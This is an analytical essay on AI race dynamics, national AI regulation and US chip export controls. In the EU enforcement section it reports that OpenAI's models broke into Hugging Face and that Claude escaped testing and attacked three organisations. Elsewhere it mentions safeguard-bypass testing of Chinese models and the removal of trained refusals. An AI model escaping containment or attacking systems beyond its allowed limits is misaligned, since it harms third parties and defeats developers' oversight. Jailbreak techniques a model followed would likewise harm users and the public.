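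With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.8, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4. At a risk of 0.45, racing therefore goes from inevitable to ruled out, because firms give up less growth by waiting for safety research when it is faster.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the developers expect of each other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so it keeps racing. If the leader expects the rival to slow down after catching up, it does better by waiting.

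Secrecy makes this kind of restraint harder, because a firm that can hide new capabilities for a time can break the pattern and build a larger lead before its rival notices. Pacing can therefore fail in the middle range if capabilities stay hidden for too long. Armstrong and colleagues warn that in a single decisive race, seeing that a rival is close encourages recklessness. In a long race, however, the same information lets each side check that the other is holding back.

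### Does a longer lead buy safety?

The formula Δ/e supports the case for a longer lead, but Δ is the distance to the closest rival, whatever its nationality. American companies hold the top places, so the company most likely to overtake Anthropic is another American one. Slowing Chinese developers would not lengthen Anthropic's lead over OpenAI or Google. It could still help if the US government made all American developers take the same precautions, because the lead that mattered would then be that of American developers over Chinese ones.

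A leader must also choose to use its lead to improve safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it does so when safety research is close behind capability, but keeps racing when safety research is far behind, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth. This is a serious problem for the argument, since caution would be most valuable when the gap is large.

An experiment with human participants gives both sides some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game of at least five rounds. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent.

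The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 players and found that the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were ahead tended to choose safety more often, and those who were behind less often.

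But the effect of a lead depended on how the player had got it. After two safe moves, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates imply no such reduction and perhaps a slight increase. These patterns need a fresh test because the researchers found them after the fact. The players also were not running AI companies, and they risked only their own winnings, whereas a real AI disaster would harm others.

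Critics of pursuing a lead worry more about how the rival will react. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that governments are giving up safety rules for three benefits they will not get: a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater national security. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety permanently for a temporary gain in speed. On this view, when each country races, both are left exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that nobody can control.

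Percentages like these are weak evidence, but the argument does not depend on them, because even a lead of eight months or more is short compared with the time it takes to rebuild a regulator or pass a new law.

Abiri's conclusion that the only way to win is "not to play" is harder to defend. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that takes more precautions than Δ/e allows loses to a less careful rival, and in Gan's model one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Abiri answers that good regulation often slows companies only a little and can even help, by giving them and their investors clear rules. If that is true of AI, the race model's central trade-off between precaution and speed mostly disappears. But much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and a car maker that meets an emissions standard is in a different position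 from a developer that delays a model for months of testing.

The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American chip controls have helped turn the idea of an arms race into a self-fulfilling prophecy, pushing China to build its own chip supply chain and blocking agreement on common safety rules. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would leave less time and money for safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to work on it together.

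The chip controls plausibly increased enmity, but Chinese companies also had strong commercial reasons to hurry. The controls also slowed those companies. In the model's terms, the controls may have raised both Δ and e, and nobody has shown which rose more.

There is better evidence that the idea of a race affects how officials view risk. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan begins by declaring a race for global dominance. According to Lawfare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in an order for the military to adopt AI that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

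Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, thinks pessimists are wrong about the effects of competition, because companies that want to release models quickly also need quick ways to find faults in them. One example is Petri, an AI agent that tests other models in realistic conversations, trying to draw out deception, sabotage or help with misuse. A separate model scores the results. In 2025 the scores for misaligned behaviour fell sharply at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as their models became more capable.

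This is progress on the behaviour Petri tests, and it shows that safety and capability can improve together. It does not show that competition caused the improvement, because there is no AI industry with less competition to compare with. Customers also reward only some kinds of safety. A business will pay for a coding assistant that does not lie about its work, but has less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers.

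### What developers have done

The most direct evidence comes from companies that have cited competitors when changing their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it requires. The revision let OpenAI adjust these requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first check that any such change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and would announce the change.

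In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if its safety measures were not ready. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that commitments by one company alone made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. His reasoning is nearly the same as the race model's. The two cases show that competition shaped what the companies promised, but not that it led either to release a more dangerous model.

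The evidence on testing time is less direct. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier ones. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to release quickly. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient, so fewer days did not necessarily mean weaker testing. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and moved resources to a faster response. OpenAI was hurrying because of a rival, but it took those resources from other planned products, and any effect on safety is speculation.

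Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos suggests that a developer can hold back a model despite competition, since the company lost sales in a crowded market. Anthropic may have been able to give up those sales because it was ahead, as supporters of a longer lead would expect. But if Zhipu's open-weight model did match Mythos at building exploits five months later, the delay gave defenders only a little time.

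The Chinese models that government testers have examined have weaker safeguards than American ones. In September 2025 CAISI tested models with a common technique for getting around safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Kimi K3 did not refuse hacking tasks when tested in July 2026. Competition could be the reason, if developers who are behind save time by doing less safety work, but so could different laws, smaller budgets or different priorities.

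Differences among American companies suggest that competition does not explain everything. Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether" from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose misalignment scores improved. All four compete in the same market and face the same Chinese rivals, so at least part of the difference must come from their own choices.

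## Comparing the rules developers face in different countries

A developer's freedom to make its own safety decisions depends on where it works and sells. China and the European Union have binding rules for AI models. In the United States, most binding rules come from the states, while the federal government relies on agreements with companies. The United Kingdom has no law written for frontier models. The table compares the main rules in force in December 2026.

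| Question | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | In California, developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Nobody specifically |
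| What must they do before release? | California: publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Assess security and file with the regulator; label AI-made content | Prepare documents on the model and its training data; above the threshold, also notify the Commission, test the model and reduce risks | Nothing; testing is optional |
| What must they report? | California: critical safety incidents within 15 days, and risks from internal use every three months | Illegal content and serious cybersecurity incidents | Serious incidents, if the model is above the threshold | Nothing specific to AI models |
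| Who can inspect? | Federal testers, if the developer agrees | The internet regulator and other ministries | The European Commission | UK AISI, if the developer agrees |
| What is the penalty? | California: up to $1 million per violation | Warnings, suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; loss of market access | None specific to AI models |

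### The United States, China and Britain

President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the US federal approach to testing. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this arrangement to create a licence requirement.

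Outsiders can't tell how well this works. The threshold is classified, and in September the White House still hadn't published the testing framework it completed in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. Liu wants federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, to check the assessments.

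CAISI also tests models by agreement, and in May it signed up Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (AI Law Wiki, 2026). According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the White House recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. That has raised doubts about the center's independence. The September White House accord is also voluntary. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

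California's law, SB 53, is the most important binding rule for American frontier developers. It is mainly a transparency law. A large developer has to publish how it will handle catastrophic risks and then follow its own plan, but the state doesn't decide how safe a model must be. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

China's rules are stricter before launch but mostly concern content. Under measures from 2023, a company must assess a chatbot's security and file the chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the public. Under a technical guide from 2024, the company should have a test bank of at least 2,000 questions on 31 risks, including threats to socialist values, discrimination and infringement of others' rights. The model should also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of forbidden questions. Since September 2025, providers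 have had to put visible labels on much AI-made content and hidden labels in its files. Chinese officials have also published a framework that covers loss of control and help with weapons, but it is voluntary. A Chinese model can therefore meet strict content rules and still attempt hacking tasks, as Kimi K3 did.

In Britain, UK AISI tests models only with the developer's consent, unless the weights are public. The government promised in 2024 to put binding duties on the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by December 2026. General laws on data protection and online safety still apply to some AI services.

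### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. Every company that supplies such a model has to document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

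A common estimate of the compute needed for training is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. By DeepSeek's own figures, the base model behind R1 used 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. A model that shook stock markets would thus have avoided the stricter duties unless the Commission had designated it on other grounds, which the Act allows. The more efficiently developers train, the less a fixed compute threshold tells regulators about what a model can do.

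The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", as the European Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If these don't settle its concerns, it has several formal powers:

1. It can demand information, and fine a developer for incomplete or misleading answers.
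2. It can evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient or its scientific panel raises an alert, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.
3. It can tell the developer to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can open proceedings that may end in a fine. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

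The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August. Evaluators may get every level of access the developer's employees have, including access to the weights, source code and the computers that run the model. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage.

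Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has powers comparable to those of the EU's AI Office, though both have more experience testing frontier models. The AI Office's weakness may be staffing. After Anthropic revealed Mythos, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Outside experts can fill some of the gap.

### One model released in two ways

Suppose two companies finish equally capable models in the same week. Each model uses 200 billion parameters per token and was trained on 100 trillion tokens, so training took about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. One company, based in Beijing, publishes its model's weights and doesn't run a service for using the model. The other, based in San Francisco, has revenue above $500 million and sells access to its model in America and Europe, but not in China.

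| Authority | What the Beijing company owes | What the San Francisco company owes |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notice to the Commission, a representative in the EU, documents, tests, risk reduction and incident reports | The same |
| California | Perhaps a model report and incident reports, but enforcement would be difficult | A safety framework, a model report, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
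| US federal government | Nothing | Nothing, though it may offer early access |
| China | Probably no filing until someone offers the model to the public in China | Nothing while it stays out of the Chinese market |
| United Kingdom | Nothing | Nothing, though it may offer early access |

Publishing the weights doesn't excuse the Beijing company from its European duties. The AI Act relieves open-source developers of some paperwork, but not if their model poses systemic risk. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, a smaller model qualifies only if its licence neither restricts commercial use nor limits the number of users. Some newer Chinese licences would probably fail that condition because they require large commercial customers to negotiate separately.

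Small changes to the example can change which rules apply. If the companies had used half as much training text, training each model would have taken 6 × 10²⁵ operations. California's law would no longer cover either company, but the EU's stricter duties still would. If the Beijing company also ran a chatbot in China, as most leading Chinese developers do, it would have to file there.

Few authorities can see either model before release. China's 2023 measures don't cover research that doesn't provide a service to the public. The San Francisco company must send California summaries of the risks from using its model internally, but it can refuse to let federal testers examine the model. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, says it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

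After release, UK AISI can download the Beijing model and test it without asking anyone, but it needs the San Francisco company's cooperation to test that company's model without safeguards. A recall by the Commission would work on the San Francisco model but not on downloaded copies of the Beijing model.

Someone could also modify the open model without anyone owing the Commission a new safety assessment. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, the threshold would be 4 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than anyone needs to remove trained refusals. The person could still break other laws by using the altered model.

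### How rules cross borders

A government can regulate foreign developers by setting conditions for entering its market. This works well on companies with customers, staff or property in the country, but less well on models that anyone can download for free. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the model weights.

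Market rules can also affect products sold elsewhere. Companies often find it cheaper to follow the EU's rules everywhere than to make two versions, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. This is likely for frontier models because training a separate European model would be extremely expensive. When a company tests a model's safety to comply with EU rules, it also learns about the model it sells in the United States. Labels, content filters and terms of service are easier to vary by country, so rules about them are less likely to spread.

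Governments can also influence developers through what they buy. A July 2025 order by Trump required US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Such conditions can apply to any company, but only if it wants the contracts.

The home government usually has the most power over an AI developer, because it has authority over the company's managers, offices and computers. In June 2026, for example, US export controls took two of Anthropic's models offline. Beijing has similar power over Moonshot and Z.ai. If it limited foreign access to their best models, as it has reportedly considered, European regulators could not restore that access.

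Companies can respond to foreign rules by keeping their models out of those markets. In 2024, Meta withheld image-capable models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea. As a rough example, if a company makes 5 percent of its sales in the EU at a profit margin of 20 percent, its profit there equals 1 percent of its worldwide sales. The largest fine is 3 percent of worldwide sales. Ignoring other costs, the company would do better to leave if it put the yearly chance of a maximum fine above one in three.

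A company that gives its model away has even less to lose by excluding Europe. But it may instead release the model there and ignore the rules, particularly if it has no assets in the EU for the Commission to seize. Strict rules can therefore drive out cautious developers more easily than careless ones.

### The EU's case against two American developers

The Commission's first major test began with two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

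Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report. On 9 October, the Commission's panel of independent experts held a special meeting on models escaping control. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the panel that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world, but she did not name them.

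On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It also wanted to know whether the attacks had hit any organisations based in the EU.

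The legal dispute is over the AI Act's exclusion for research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Lawyers argue that the exclusion puts both incidents outside the Commission's authority, since both happened during tests. The exclusion is meant to let developers find dangerous behaviour before customers do. If every bad laboratory result could lead to a fine, companies might test less or record less.

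The Commission can reasonably answer that the Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that may come from a model's development. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, so it hardly fits an escape.

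Much may depend on whether the model was already on the European market. If it was, the company's continuing duties would apply to it even during further tests. If it was an unreleased prototype, the company would have a stronger case for the exemption. A court could also distinguish a test that stays inside a laboratory from one that breaks into someone else's computers, which harms people the exemption was never meant to put at risk.

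*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish their models on Hugging Face or GitHub alongside a paper may fall under the EU AI Act. Under a broad reading of the exemption, a professor sharing a small model could have legal duties while a large company testing a dangerous one would have none.

The Commission's powers have already been useful, because they let it demand answers after the voluntary documents fell short. But OpenAI and Anthropic are relatively easy to regulate, since both do business in Europe and have reasons to cooperate. A Chinese developer with no European office that ignored the same demand would be a harder test of whether the EU can regulate developers abroad.

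### Are differing rules a problem?

American politicians have argued most openly about differing AI rules, because their states have different laws. Trump has called for one federal standard to replace a "patchwork" of 50 state regimes, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to Pillsbury (2026). In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which would freeze state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

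When rules differ, legislators in one place can try an idea and others can copy it without a treaty, as the draft shows. Its duties for frontier developers closely follow the laws of California and New York and a bill from Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state laws and rules abroad increasingly share a core requirement that developers write and publish a safety framework.

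It is less clear that they copied it because it worked. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and the Commission's powers for four months. Results will also be hard to compare because the same model usually serves customers under several regimes. If a European investigation makes developers more careful, California's incident figures may improve for reasons unrelated to its own law. Governments can more easily compare narrower things, such as whether a 15-day deadline for incident reports produces better information than the 72 hours New York will allow.

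Overlapping rules create extra work for the largest developers, but the burden is easy to exaggerate. A company may have to report the same incident to California, New York and the European Union, with different forms and deadlines. It can investigate the incident once, however, and one good safety framework can satisfy much of what each regime requires. A startup or university laboratory with no legal department has more reason to complain. Common definitions and forms would help it without requiring every government to choose the same level of safety.

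Gaps between the regimes are more dangerous than overlaps. Overlapping rules cost money, but a gap can let a developer use a powerful model internally for months with no government entitled to inspect it. A single standard would close such gaps only if it were at least as demanding as the rules it replaced. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the American draft the best federal safety framework anyone has proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. If federal law set a minimum and let states go further, they could keep experimenting with their own rules, though this would create some extra paperwork.

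## Deciding who may use advanced chips

Washington cannot regulate Chinese laboratories, but it can restrict the American chips they train on. Export controls require a government licence before listed goods go to certain countries or customers. Unlike most rules in California or Brussels, they take effect before a model exists. They are also imprecise, because the chips used to train a dangerous model can also be used to recommend products for an online shop.

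### Why chips are easier to control than models

Only a few companies design the leading AI chips, above all the American firms Nvidia and AMD, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones. The United States claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, so Nvidia cannot avoid its export controls by shipping from Taiwan. Chips are physical goods that have to be delivered, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them for nothing. Frontier training also takes thousands of chips linked together, and a building that holds them is hard to hide because it needs so much electricity.

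The Cairo Review traces the idea of chips as a chokepoint to AI safety researchers who wanted to prevent misuse by anyone. Around 2021 and 2022 the focus shifted to China, and in October 2022 the Biden administration imposed the first sweeping controls.

In December 2025 Trump announced that China could buy Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip if the US government received a 25 percent fee. The Commerce Department has considered such sales case by case since January, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The January rule, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of each product to China at half the amount shipped to US customers and requires buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Washington still bars Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B300 and GB300.

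### Routes around the controls

A Chinese developer that cannot buy a restricted chip directly has four main alternatives.

| Route | Where the chips end up | Legal before November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying through a foreign subsidiary | A third country | Only with a licence |
| Buying from a reseller | China or a third country | Only with a licence |
| Smuggling | China | No |
| Renting | A third country | Generally yes |

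On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, issued *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It states that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is located, and that this has been the law since November 2023. The reminder suggests that some sellers had ignored or misread the rule.

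Resale is harder to detect because the buyer can look like any other customer. When a cloud company in Singapore orders chips, the seller may not know, or may prefer not to know, who will end up with them.

The evidence of smuggling is patchy. Bloomberg has seen documents showing Moonshot renting 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so Moonshot would have rented about 256, compared with the 3,800 Mistral used to train Large 4. If genuine, the documents show that banned chips reach China, but not that Moonshot could train a flagship model on them. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, 2026, *3 takeaways from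 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*).

Renting used to be the easiest way for Chinese developers to use advanced chips. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security took the position that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. The chips stayed in Malaysia or Thailand and never entered China. For a developer, renting is almost as good as owning the chips, because the developer can send its code and data to the data centre, train a model there and download the finished weights.

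In July Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He said this broke US export rules. Buying the servers without a licence would have broken them, but the legal position on the Thai chips is less clear, because renting was generally allowed at the time. In its later rule, the government asserts that some earlier arrangements of this kind were illegal, but the law firm Morrison Foerster considers its assertions contestable.

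### The November rule

The Commerce Department released its rule on renting advanced chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, which means that it applies while the government collects comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027. The department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen this happen before.

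The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has three main parts, covering remote access, exports to five countries and chip manufacturing.

The remote-access part applies to data centres anywhere in the world. Its main target is China, but it covers every country under a US arms embargo, and Macau. A data centre operator has to work through these questions:

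1. Does the customer, or the company that ultimately owns it, have its headquarters in one of those places?
2. Does the operator provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to such companies, counting all data centres that work together as one?
3. Is the work something other than a commercial recommender system, such as the software that chooses posts or products for users?

If the answer to all three questions is yes, a licence is required, and the government decides case by case. The exporter must apply before a sale. If an existing data centre later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator must apply. Owners and operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters because a Malaysian operator will want more chips, even though it may have little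 else to fear from the US government.

The unit is called total processing performance, or TPP. For one chip it is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits.

A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a total processing performance (TPP) of 16,000, so 750 such chips reach the threshold of 12 million. Suppose a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, rents 500 of them to a Chinese company. Their combined TPP is 8 million, so the rental needs no licence under this part of the rule. If the company asks for 300 more, the total rises to 12.8 million and the rental needs a licence. Putting the extra chips in a second building makes no difference if the two sites share work over a network.

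The limit is low for training a frontier model but still allows useful work. If a training run uses 40 percent of the chips' theoretical speed, a cluster at the limit performs about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate, training the base model behind DeepSeek's R1, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would take four months, and a run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, would take more than ten years. Using 8-bit numbers could halve both times. A developer could also rent from several unconnected data centres, each under the limit. That would not help much with one large training run, but it would be enough for many small experiments or for serving customers.

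The exemption for recommender systems may be the weakest point. ByteDance runs TikTok and Alibaba runs online shops, so both have a legitimate reason to rent large numbers of chips for recommendations. But both also train competitive AI models on the same kind of hardware, and an operator would need to know what its customer's software does to tell the two uses apart.

#### Five countries and the chip factories

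Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final user is. The government says chips sent to these countries are more likely than normal to be passed on, and the commerce secretary can add other countries. According to Stan, companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporters file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. The exemption does not cover renting a large cluster to a Chinese developer, which falls under the separate remote-access requirement.

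The part on manufacturing covers companies that design chips but pay a factory such as TSMC to make them. A Chinese company could order AI chips through a designer in another country, so US rules already treat an advanced chip as a restricted AI chip until someone shows otherwise. An April rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) allowed three ways to do so: the designer could be on a government-approved list, an approved packaging company could handle the chip, or the designer could meet the criteria for an "authorized" one. The November rule gives fewer of these options to designers that are based in countries that need a licence for AI chips, or that are owned by companies based there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this affects both the factories that make the chips and the companies that package and test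 them.

The rule also formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled exports of some model weights. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

### Who is on the Entity List

A week after releasing the rule, the Commerce Department put the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and six related firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. The government will now normally refuse licences to sell them controlled American items. The department cited a "significant risk" that the firms are, or will become, involved in passing advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department did not say they had done so. Megaspeed says it does lawful business and complies with US export controls.

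American authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and they blacklisted it about two weeks after the first news reports of an affair between Jensen Huang and a former Megaspeed executive. They suspect the former executive of spying for China, an accusation China calls groundless. *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained that the Commerce Department was too slow. Publicity may have influenced the timing more than any new evidence did.

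The seven firms were the first additions to the list since October 2025. In 2025, a committee from several government departments approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, Reuters reported in June. A State Department official had earlier accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

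Leaving DeepSeek off the list probably affects its access to chips less than it seems to. Any company headquartered in China already needs a licence for advanced American chips, so listing DeepSeek would mainly make a refusal more certain and extend the licence requirement to other American goods. Listing an intermediary has more effect, because until November a Singapore company with no Chinese parent could buy the chips much more freely.

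An intermediary can also reappear under another name. A rule extending the list's restrictions to affiliates of listed companies would make this harder, but the government suspended it in November 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027, so for now officials have to find and name each firm.

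### What a delay is worth

The first reports of the rule's effects are mostly forecasts. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, was behind schedule before the rule arrived. Reuters reported in late November that the time between Moonshot's releases would grow from six months to 12 or more only if the company lost all its overseas computing power. Existing providers had until February to get licences, so neither company had yet felt the rule's full effect.

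Suppose a follower is six months behind the frontier on the day it releases a model, and releases a new one every six months. As the frontier moves on, its lag grows from six months to 12 just before the next release, for an average of nine. If it releases only once a year, the lag grows from six months to 18 and averages 12. In general,

average lag = L + T/2,

where L is the lag at release and T is the time between releases. With n equally good developers that take turns at regular intervals, the average lag of the best available model is L + T/(2n).

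| | Release every 6 months | Release every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Lag at release | 6 months | 6 months |
| Lag just before the next release | 12 months | 18 months |
| Average, one developer | 9 months | 12 months |
| Average, best of four developers | 6.75 months | 7.5 months |

Doubling the interval thus adds three months to one company's average lag, but less than one month to that of a country with four such companies. This assumes that the frontier advances steadily, that each developer sticks to its schedule and releases no improvements in between, and that L stays the same. The last assumption is the most doubtful. A chip shortage could also make each new model weaker. If that raised L to nine months, one developer's average lag at the doubled interval would be 15 months. But a company that releases less often could save up its compute and ideas for a better model.

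Evaluators who compare only release dates would miss a slower schedule, because they measure L, which is six months in both columns. They would see the difference if they used Epoch AI's method, which is based on the best model available on each day.

### Can Chinese developers do without the chips?

China's own chips are the obvious replacement, and they already have a large share of the home market. Meituan used them to train LongCat 2.0. The Cairo Review cites Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China as a sign that Chinese companies are hard to slow down.

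However, market share does not measure how good the chips are or whether there are enough of them. Moonshot expects to take twice as long over each model without its overseas chips, so domestic chips are not a full substitute. Meituan's model proves that companies can switch, but the other companies' behaviour suggests that switching is still difficult. The controls probably slow Chinese developers now but also give Chinese chip makers more customers, whose spending funds improvements that will weaken later controls. Selling H200s to China does the reverse, helping developers now but taking customers from Chinese chip makers. This trade-off may be why American policy has been so inconsistent.

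Chinese developers can also get more out of the chips they have. Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached the best American systems with comparatively little compute, according to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026). But K3 is not strong evidence of efficiency, because outsiders don't know what Moonshot used, and American accusers say it had banned chips and learned from an American model. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 is a clearer example, if the company's account is accurate. The model has 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times. It is still well behind the leaders on Artificial Analysis's index.

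Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, an American developer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent growth in capabilities had come mainly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more hardware. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high.

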